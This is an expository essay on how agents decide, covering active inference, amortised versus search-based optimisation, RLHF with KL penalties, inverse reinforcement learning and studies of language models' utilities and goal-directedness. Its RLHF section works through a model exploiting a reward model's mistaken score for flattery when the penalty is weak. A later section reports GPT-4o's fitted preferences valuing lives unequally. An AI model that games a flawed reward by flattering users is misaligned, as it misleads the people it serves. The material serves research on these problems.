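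Active inference needs more restrictions than utility theory, because its defender also has to fix the strength of the agent's preferences, its prior over policies, and which uncertain events count as hidden states. Once these are fixed, a version of the coin toss could distinguish the two theories. Suppose a diner likes four unfamiliar dishes equally and has no habit of choosing either lotteries or certain dishes. If the result of a lottery counts as a hidden state, then under active inference the odds that she chooses a coin toss between two dishes over one dish for certain are 2^γ to 1, where γ is her confidence in her scores. The odds that she chooses an equal draw among all four over the certain dish are 4^γ to 1.

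If she chose the toss two times in three, γ would be 1, and she should choose the four-way draw four times in five. Expected utility over the dishes gives her no reason to favour either lottery. An economist could explain a preference for the toss by adding a taste for suspense, but would then need to say in advance how much more suspenseful a draw among four dishes is.

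## Building artificial agents from learned policies and planning

An economist can predict which way a driver will turn without knowing how she decides, but an engineer building a driverless taxi has to choose how it decides. At each junction, the taxi's computer can search through the possible routes or run a neural network that has already learned which turn to make.

### Searching now or learning in advance

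In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimisation, which searches for an answer at the moment of choice, from amortised optimisation, which trains a network to output one. In each new situation s, a direct optimiser searches again for the action a with the highest value U(s, a).

An amortised optimiser learns from N examples, each of which pairs a situation sᵢ with a good action aᵢ. Training adjusts the settings φ of a network f to minimise the average error

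(1/N) Σ L(aᵢ, f_φ(sᵢ)),

where L measures how far the network's output is from the good action. After training, the agent only has to calculate f_φ(s). In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the good actions, so the agent uses rewards to improve the network instead.

"Amortised" means that the computation used in training is spread over many later decisions. If training takes as much computation as 10,000 searches, and running the network takes a hundredth as much as one search, then training and running the network takes less computation in total than searching every time after about 10,100 decisions.

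Millidge argues that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best action even if nobody had ever taken it, while an amortised one would only reproduce the pattern of solutions in its examples more exactly. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, but a network that learns from games may need millions of them. Search does worse when there are a great many possible actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent can't observe everything that matters.

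### Is a trained network a habit?

Millidge links amortised optimisation to model-free control and direct optimisation to model-based control, and thinks people use both. The two methods resemble habit and planning, but the match is incomplete because a network can take a goal as one of its inputs. Suppose a taxi's network has learned from trips to thousands of addresses. If the commuter enters her firm's new address, the taxi turns right on the first Monday without searching for a route, so it would count as goal-directed in a devaluation test.

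The network can adapt only to what its inputs can express and its training covered. If the commuter wants to avoid toll roads but the network has no input for that preference, it will keep choosing them until someone retrains it. Language models accept a much wider range of goals because people can describe what they want in words.

An agent that plans by search can also appear to act from habit when its information is out of date. A taxi that plans with last year's records will drive to the old building, just as a colleague would who never saw the announcement of the move.

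Reasoning models, language models that write out their working before they answer, make the distinction even harder to draw. A trained network produces each word, but the written steps let the model do more computing on a hard question. Millidge regards step-by-step prompting as a basic form of direct optimisation. He thought that networks without loops could not easily search internally, but several commenters on the essay doubted this.

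### How AlphaZero turns planning into a fast response

In AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, search and a learned policy improve each other. A network suggests promising moves and estimates how good each position is. The search concentrates on these moves and uses the estimates to avoid playing every line to the end. The network then trains on the results of the search. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on Millidge's essay, notes that learned policies can guide search and that search can improve the data from which policies learn.

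Guidance from the network greatly reduces the number of move sequences the search has to consider. If each position allows 30 moves, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, but only 81 if the search considers just the three most promising moves each time.

Suppose the network initially gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.2. The search finds that A loses a piece three moves later, so it selects B. Training on this result might raise the network's probability for B to 0.6. In the next similar position, the network gives B the highest probability before any search begins, and the search can focus on what happens after B.

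Maisto and colleagues' agent also stored the results of its planning, but separately for each state, whereas a network can apply what it has learned to new positions. In both agents, a response grows stronger because planning favoured it, not because of repetition alone.

Planning of this kind would not adapt fully to a new goal. If the players had to try to lose, the network would still suggest winning moves. The search would correct these suggestions only when it reached the end of a game, because the estimates for unfinished positions also come from training under the old goal.

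### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models also combine a learned disposition with a reward. They first train a model to predict text, then usually train it further on example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, and adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

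The developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which is typically the language model as it was before this stage. The new policy π maximises

J = Σ π(x) r(x) − β D(π‖π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for reply x, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. It starts by defining

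π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β ln [π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z.

Substituting this for r(x) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference probability times the exponential of the scaled reward. This closely resembles the formula for policy compression, except that π₀ doesn't depend on the new policy.

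Suppose the reference policy gives an evasive reply 60 per cent of the time, a correct one 30 per cent and a flattering one 10 per cent. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but the score for flattery is a mistake.

| β | Evasive | Correct | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% | 14% |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% |

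A moderate penalty makes correct replies more common, but a weak one lets the model exploit the error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF typically includes the penalty because of this danger.

### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and e^(r(x)/β) as the evidence. The evidence term comes from assuming that the model's replies are optimal for the reward. The fine-tuned model approximates the posterior.

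They argue that this explains why the penalty is necessary even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring reply, or divides it among replies that tie. A model that wrote the same excellent story for everyone would be optimal, but few people would want it. Researchers have seen language models trained on reward alone lose fluency and variety in this way, in tasks from translation to dialogue.

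The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a model never to swear can define the target as the model's original distribution without the replies that contain swear words. She can then train a model to approximate this target, or leave the original unchanged and discard replies with swear words as it generates them. Training is amortised, so each later reply needs little computing, while discarding replies needs no training but more computing each time.

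Korbak and colleagues argue that minimising divergence, rather than maximising reward, explains why RLHF succeeds. Maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, and another method that minimises a divergence but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning works about as well as RLHF. This is a good reason to care about the whole distribution of replies, but RLHF still needs the reward because it defines the target.

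The "evidence" also differs from ordinary data because the developer creates it by choosing r and β. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing these settings. Their account also doesn't explain an earlier finding that reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

The exact result also describes a model that has reached the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has diverged by a certain amount. It cites a finding that, for a given divergence, penalties increased the reward model's score but not the true reward.

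### Do reasoning models keep the penalty?

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Many use GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The original version included a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, but developers made different choices about this penalty in 2025 and 2026.

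*DAPO* (2025) has no such penalty, and *UloRL* (2025) follows it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets β to zero, on the grounds that the penalty steadies ordinary RLHF but limits the search for new ways of reasoning. Its developers wanted the model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely did. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because two copies of the model would not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

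The formula for π* shows how the penalty can limit the use of a new strategy. Suppose the starting model finds a correct solution once in 10¹² attempts, and only that solution earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.04, the best policy would produce that solution only 7 per cent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a reply with zero probability under the reference policy must stay at zero. Even without the penalty, a model can't learn from a solution it never produces.

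Other developers keep the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the way GRPO estimates the divergence and reports that the best strength varies by subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. This may be because mathematical answers can be checked automatically, and an automatic check is usually harder to exploit than a reward model. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists other problems the penalty is meant to limit, including drifting language and the loss of earlier abilities.

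A third option is to let the reference policy change. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates it periodically, and *ARMOR* (2026) studies training that resets it to the best model so far. The "prior" then reflects what the model has recently learned, so the penalty slows change without tying the model to its original behaviour.

*ARMOR* also explains why a model can lose variety despite the divergence penalty. The penalty applies to replies that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not to the absence of likely ones. If the reference policy uses four methods equally often, a model that uses only one of them has a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With β at 0.04, the penalty is only 0.055 units of reward, so a small advantage for one method can outweigh it.

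Direct comparisons give mixed results. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised a small model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 41.5 per cent to 53.4 per cent with the penalty and 54.0 per cent without it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty discouraged departures from the policy that had just generated the training data, so it steadied each update rather than preserving an original model.

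*DAPO* drops the reference penalty but keeps a restraint that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a certain proportion in one round. These changes can still add up. If a token's probability rises by 20 per cent each round, it goes from 0.01 to more than 0.5 in 22 rounds. The starting policy still affects what the model tries, but training no longer penalises the model for moving away from it.

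### Active inference agents on a grid and in games

Agents built explicitly on active inference are much smaller. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) studied how the choice of preference distribution affects an agent that has to cross a three-by-three grid. The agent didn't know at first how its moves would change its position. It scored all 256 sequences of four moves, six of which led to the goal.

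A "hard" goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one square, while a "soft" goal spread it according to distance. Some agents also had a different intermediate goal for each step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard intermediate goals succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Those with soft intermediate goals took longer and sometimes failed later. Without intermediate goals, the share of agents that succeeded fell sharply at around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 per cent in most episodes. Soft goals worked slightly better than hard ones when there were no intermediate goals.

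The most successful agents learned less about the grid, because the researchers had in effect given them the route. Agents without intermediate goals found all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a route were blocked. The study compared active inference agents only with one another, so it doesn't show how they would perform against reinforcement learning agents.

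*AXIOM* (2025) compares an agent of the same name with reinforcement learning. The agent divides a video game's screen into objects and learns how each kind of object moves and what happens when objects meet. It adds parts to its model when it encounters something new and merges redundant parts. To act, it predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the lowest expected free energy.

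AXIOM's developers built ten simple games and used them to compare AXIOM with BBF, a model-free agent, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. The table gives average total rewards over ten runs for seven of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
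| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

By its developers' own averages, AXIOM was best in six games, tied for best in two, and came last in Drive and Cross, although they write that it did as well as or better than both BBF and DreamerV3 in every game. It won Hunt and Gold by very large margins. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, but planning took another 252 to 534 milliseconds, so each step took longer than BBF's 135.

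These results support AXIOM's model of objects more than its use of expected free energy. Without the information gain, AXIOM maximises expected utility using the same kind of model, and this version scored higher on average than the full version in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The developers explain that seeking information sometimes led AXIOM into situations that lowered its score.

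AXIOM also depends on assumptions that its developers supplied. When they set by hand the distance at which objects interact, its average score rose in nine games. The games suit an agent that expects a few distinct objects in smooth motion, and 10,000 steps is very little experience for the other agents. In games where BBF and DreamerV3 seemed to have learned nothing, they improved with longer training. The developers acknowledge that they have not yet applied AXIOM to more complex games, such as Atari games or Minecraft.

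### Habits for simulated people

An engineer may also want an agent to have habits because people have them. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMS, a system that controls simulated people in three-dimensional homes using a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter. GEMS separates the two kinds of control more literally than an earlier design in *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021), which put both into one network.

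GEMS takes its habits from a list of 571 behaviours that Bao and colleagues compiled from existing studies and data, rather than learning them. Each habit has a cue that triggers it. A language model selects habits to suit each character and gives each one a strength, H, between 0 and 1. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to propose actions for the current goal, imagine their consequences and rate the results. The proposals come from a trained network that takes the goal as an input, so even this controller relies on amortised optimisation.

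The arbiter adds habit and value together, as in Miller and colleagues' model. It gives a weight of w to Q, the action's value for the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and a weight of 1 − w to H, the action's habit strength, then chooses the action with the highest total. The weight w depends on the character's general preference for goals and falls when she is stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded. Suppose continuing to cook has a Q of 0.9 and an H of 0, while checking the phone has a Q of 0.3 and an H of 0.7. With w at 0.4, cooking scores 0.36 and the phone 0.54, so she checks her phone. With w at 0.7, cooking scores 0.63 and the phone 0.42, so she keeps cooking.

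Bao and colleagues tested GEMS on 30 everyday goals, such as preparing dinner, with five runs of each. A language model rated its behaviour for naturalness, coherence and fit with the character's personality, giving it an average of 88.2 out of 100, against 72.3 for the next best system. That system had the same store of habits, so the way GEMS triggers and weighs them seems to matter. In paired comparisons, 94 human raters judged GEMS's behaviour more human-like than real human behaviour 43.4 per cent of the time in one test and 46.3 per cent in another, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

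This study compares GEMS only with other agents based on language models, not with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also measures resemblance to people, which is a different aim from earning reward. When Bao and colleagues gave goals more weight, the characters generally completed tasks more efficiently, but they seemed most human-like at an intermediate weight.

### Choosing how to describe an agent

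A designer who describes an agent as a set of learned responses has reason to ask which changes won't show up in its inputs, since the agent will need new training to handle them. If she describes it as a utility maximiser, she has to state what it should achieve, and she can see that with more computing time, an agent that searches may take actions nobody has seen it take. The Bayesian description helps her separate what the starting policy contributes from what the reward adds.

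An engineer can't tell from an agent's score in familiar conditions whether it plans or follows a learned policy. Suppose one taxi searches for its routes and another uses a network trained to copy those routes, and both complete 98 per cent of their trips. If the engineer closes a bridge and updates the map, the searching taxi will immediately avoid the bridge. The other will do so only if its network takes closures as an input and has learned to use them. Extra computing time may also improve the searching taxi's routes, but not those of a network that runs once.

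A high score doesn't show that fine-tuning performed a particular Bayesian update either. We can describe any new policy π as an update of a reference policy π₀ that allows the same replies, by defining the reward afterwards as β ln [π(x)/π₀(x)]. The claim becomes testable when the developer fixes the reward and β in advance. In the example of the three replies, with β at 1, the odds of a flattering reply over a correct one should rise by a factor of e (about 2.7). If they rise tenfold, the model has not reached the posterior, even if its score is high.

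## Inferring what an agent wants when it also acts from habit

A navigation app that learns from its user has to infer why she chooses a route. Suppose the commuter can still reach her firm's new building by the old route if she doubles back at the end. Over 20 mornings, she takes the old route 15 times and the new one 5 times. Two observers try to work out which she prefers.

One observer assumes she maximises utility but makes random errors, so that the odds of her taking the old route are e^Δ, where Δ is the extra utility it gives her. The odds were 3 to 1, so Δ is ln 3, or about 1.10. He concludes that she prefers the old route, perhaps because she likes the shops.

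The other observer thinks she has a habit that favours the old route by prior odds of 9 to 1, so the odds of her taking it are 9e^Δ. These equal 3 when Δ is ln(1/3), or −1.10, so this observer infers from the same 20 mornings that she prefers the new route, and by the same amount.

Watching her for longer would not bring the observers' estimates closer together if the proportions stayed the same. After 2,000 mornings, the estimates would still differ by ln 9, or 2.20. An app that used the first observer's method could make the problem worse, because each time it suggested the old route and she took it, her habit would grow stronger and the app would become more confident in its estimate.

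### Any reward fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many of its methods make the first observer's assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without it. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes as well as its good sense.

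Even an observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly can't recover R. For any policy, some possible planner would produce it whatever the reward, so the policy is compatible with every reward function. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that however a helper acts, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the worst shortfall any helper could have.

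It seems natural to reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. But for a driver who always turns left, these are all very simple:

- She maximises reward, and a left turn has a reward of 1 and anything else 0.
- She minimises reward, and a left turn has a reward of −1 and anything else 0.
- She ignores reward and turns left, and every action has a reward of 0.

Each of these explanations takes little more information to describe than the policy itself. A sensible explanation, that she wants to be on time but turns left when distracted, also has to specify what distracts her and how much. Reversing the signs in that explanation gives another that is about as simple, that she wants to be late but is bad at achieving that.

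Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, so their result assumes a reasonable programming language. They argue only informally that sensible explanations are more complex, noting for example that people disagree about what counts as a bias. The reversed explanation is a problem even if sensible explanations are not more complex. It also fits her behaviour in every environment, so moving her to a new town would not rule it out. By contrast, if an agent is known to be perfectly rational, an observer who sees enough environments can in principle recover its reward function up to its zero point and unit.

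### Assumptions and interventions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann think observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. If an observer assumed that the commuter would rather be on time than late, they could estimate her preferences and her habit together, much as existing methods estimate preferences alongside short-sightedness. The 9-to-1 prior is itself an assumption about her planner and needs its own evidence.

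Changing how much practice she has with each route would provide that evidence. A toll on the old route would not, because although it would show how much she cares about money, both observers would expect it to change the odds by the same factor. Suppose her prior comes from counts of 180 drives by the old route and 20 by the new one, and roadworks then close the old route for 100 mornings. When it reopens, the counts are 180 and 120, so the prior odds have fallen to 1.5 to 1. The second observer now predicts that she will take the old route on a third of mornings, while the first still predicts three-quarters. This test works only if she learns nothing new about the new route while she has to take it.

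Habit is also a more likely explanation if she takes the old route mainly when she is rushed, because practised responses influence people most when they have little time.

### How people tell a plan from a habit

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) used online experiments to test whether people allow for habit when they predict what someone else will do. In one, 264 people watched a character on a map take the same route between work and home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. People who had seen eight trips were more likely to expect the old route, but 86 per cent of them still predicted the shortcut, compared with 94 per cent of those who had seen two.

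In another version, people read about a commuter named Bob and estimated how likely he was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days of commuting. When the instructions mentioned that Bob might have formed a habit, the average estimate rose from about 0.3 after 5 days and levelled off at around 0.5. When the instructions left out habit, the number of days did not significantly affect the estimates.

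People may therefore underestimate the role of habit on familiar routes. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available in a virtual maze after nine repetitions. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but most people watching the commuter would probably start with the first observer's assumption.

Participants were much more inclined to expect a habit when the action was turning a door knob. In this scenario, a new employee has heard that his office door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In another experiment, where his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average was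 33 if he was rushing to a meeting and 64 if he hesitated first. So participants used both practice and speed as evidence of habit, as researchers do.

These judgements also affected blame. When the employee jammed the door and trapped a colleague, people blamed him less if he was used to turning knobs that way. They blamed him more for an accident than for a habit, perhaps because an accident seems easier to prevent.

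### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers can ask a language model to make thousands of choices, which makes it easier to study than a commuter. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

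Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse) in less than 1 per cent of triples, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them in a quarter. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When larger models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

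Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems that increasingly guide their decisions.

They presented each pair in both orders, which removes one habit-like bias, since a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent. But a learned response to the words describing an outcome would persist in either order, so the fitted utility would include it, just as the first observer's estimate included the commuter's habit. The lottery results are harder to explain by such responses, because the models also had to take account of probabilities.

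Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) suggests that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, without necessarily making the trained agent pursue reward. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, adds that an agent's values consist of many learned tendencies, or shards, each active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. A shard may involve planning towards an outcome, so it need not be a habit. An agent with several shards could still choose consistently on one kind of question and differently on others.

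A good test is therefore to estimate a model's utilities from one kind of behaviour and use them to predict another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) did this with seven models. It first repeated the choice procedure with religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. They were told that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

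| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could produce better work when the prompt urged them to, so an incentive could have had an effect. Zhou and Ackerman also report that offering a high-ranked outcome did no better than offering none. This counts against the possibility that the low-ranked outcomes, most of which still involved saving lives, were incentive enough.

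A defender of utility functions could also reply that the models treated the sponsor as fictional. But the models did worse work for harmful causes, which counts against this, although training may have taught them to respond badly to any mention of such causes. The same paper describes work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The evidence so far suggests that models have consistent preferences that influence some kinds of behaviour. This is closer to shard theory than to the idea that a single utility function drives everything a model does.

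The wording of a question can also matter a great deal. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined an earlier study of moral dilemmas that had used the question "Should I pull the lever?", which can lead a model to refuse or to flatter the user. With a revised prompt for the trolley problem, GPT-4o, like the reasoning models, gave the utilitarian answer at least 99 per cent of the time. A researcher using only the original wording might have mistaken an effect of the wording for a difference in values.

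### Ability, effort and distraction

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

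Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The tower would average 15 centimetres if the model picked blocks at random, and 17 if it measured them as well as it can. A model whose tower reaches 16, halfway between the two, has a goal-directedness of 0.5.

The researchers estimated what each model could do by testing parts of the task separately. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Prompting a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models may do better, though the definition still applies to them.

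A high score wouldn't show that a model plans, since habit could also produce one. Everitt and colleagues also used the number of repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output. They acknowledge that this count can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for distraction instead. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the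 key 67 per cent of the time.

The agent could see the whole grid, so it had no need to carry the key in case a door appeared. It may have learned from its training text that keys are worth having. That would be a tendency triggered by context, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent pursued the key as a goal or responded to it out of habit.

### An outcome devaluation test for a language model

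No published study seems to have run a full outcome devaluation test on a language model. Arghal and colleagues' test with a useless key comes close, but their agent was not first trained with a key that earned a reward that later became worthless.

Such a test could use an agent with two tools, one that earns red credits and one that earns blue credits of equal value. Researchers would train it by reinforcement and save copies after, say, 1,000 and 100,000 episodes. They would then take the tools away and tell each copy that red credits now reduce its score. This message would have to stay in the model's context, because a new conversation would erase it. The researchers would then return the tools without showing any credits. A goal-directed agent should avoid the red tool from its first move. If the copy with more training kept using the red tool more often than the other copy, that would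 be evidence of habit.

The researchers would need to check that each copy had understood the message, but asking it to state its goal may not be enough. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, asked agents managing share portfolios what their goals were. After their goals had been switched, agents that no longer stated the assigned goal nearly always described a mixture of that goal and the competing one. A better check would be to offer each copy a direct choice between a red credit and a blue one.

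Experiments on language models also need controls that experiments on rats don't. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in them. None ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from text about people. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a trained model with an identical copy that has only read about the training. If the copy also kept using the red tool, researchers couldn't conclude that practice had created a habit in the trained model. Schulz and Scheuber add that researchers must first check, on another task, that the copy can use such a description. Long training might also have made the trained model worse at following instructions in general, so researchers should test it with a new instruction about something it has never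 practised.

They could also vary how much the agent is allowed to reason. If it used the red tool when it had to act at once but avoided it after writing out its reasoning, the result would resemble the experiments in which people gave practised responses only under time pressure. Each choice should come from a separate run, so that the agent isn't just repeating its own earlier output.

Researchers could directly check an observer's conclusions about an agent built from separate controllers. Bao and colleagues' program calculates a habit strength and a goal value for each action of its simulated people. An observer could try to estimate both from the actions alone, and researchers could then compare the estimates with the program's numbers.

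### Goals as models of how things should be

Predictive processing treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. The online essay *On Goal-Models* proposes describing goals without a utility function, using a goal-model that resembles an agent's model of the world but represents how the agent wants the world to be.

A utility function scores every possible world, usually based on a few simple features, while a goal-model covers fewer situations in more detail. An architect may have a rich idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without being able to score every other cathedral, or to say what chance of getting one she would accept in exchange for another. She keeps changing the design to bring it closer to her ideal, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

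This works best when the agent is already near its goal. A student who hopes to run a large company can't steer towards that job by small corrections, so she first has to choose among plans. The essay suggests she chooses the plan that best fits her idea of who she is, which would make even this choice a kind of steering. One reader asked where such identities come from, and a reply traced them to past rewards. If that is right, the account still needs a theory of how reward shapes an agent.

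The essay admits that the idea is undeveloped, but another reply offers a working example, the decision transformer, a network that learns to predict what agents do and then acts by predicting the actions of an agent that succeeds. It has no utility function, and it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 900 drivers take the motorway and 80 per cent of them arrive on time, while 100 take a back road and 95 per cent arrive on time. Of the 815 punctual drivers, 720 took the motorway, so a network that imitates punctual drivers will choose the motorway 88 per cent of the time. The same calculation made the commuter's left turn probable, except that here the prior comes from other people's behaviour.

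The three descriptions lead to different expectations in unfamiliar situations, provided that researchers fix the outcomes in advance, since otherwise any behaviour maximises something.

| Description | The goal becomes worthless in a familiar setting | The goal stays the same in a new setting | The agent must choose between two unfamiliar outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | It stops as soon as it understands the change | It uses the best means it can work out | It ranks them the same way however the question is worded |
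| Context-triggered tendencies | It may continue while the old cues are present | It does well only if something there triggers a suitable tendency | Its choice depends on which tendencies the wording triggers |
| Goal-model | It stops if the change alters its idea of what it is aiming for | It corrects its course when the goal is near, but may struggle when it is far away | It may have no settled ranking |

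An agent could match different rows in different settings. Mazeika and colleagues' results on lotteries fit the first row, while the effect of wording on moral dilemmas fits the second. The prediction about distance from the goal is the hardest to test, because most agents do worse on longer tasks anyway. Arghal and colleagues' agent made more mistakes further from its goal, but mainly on the larger grids, where planning a route is also harder.
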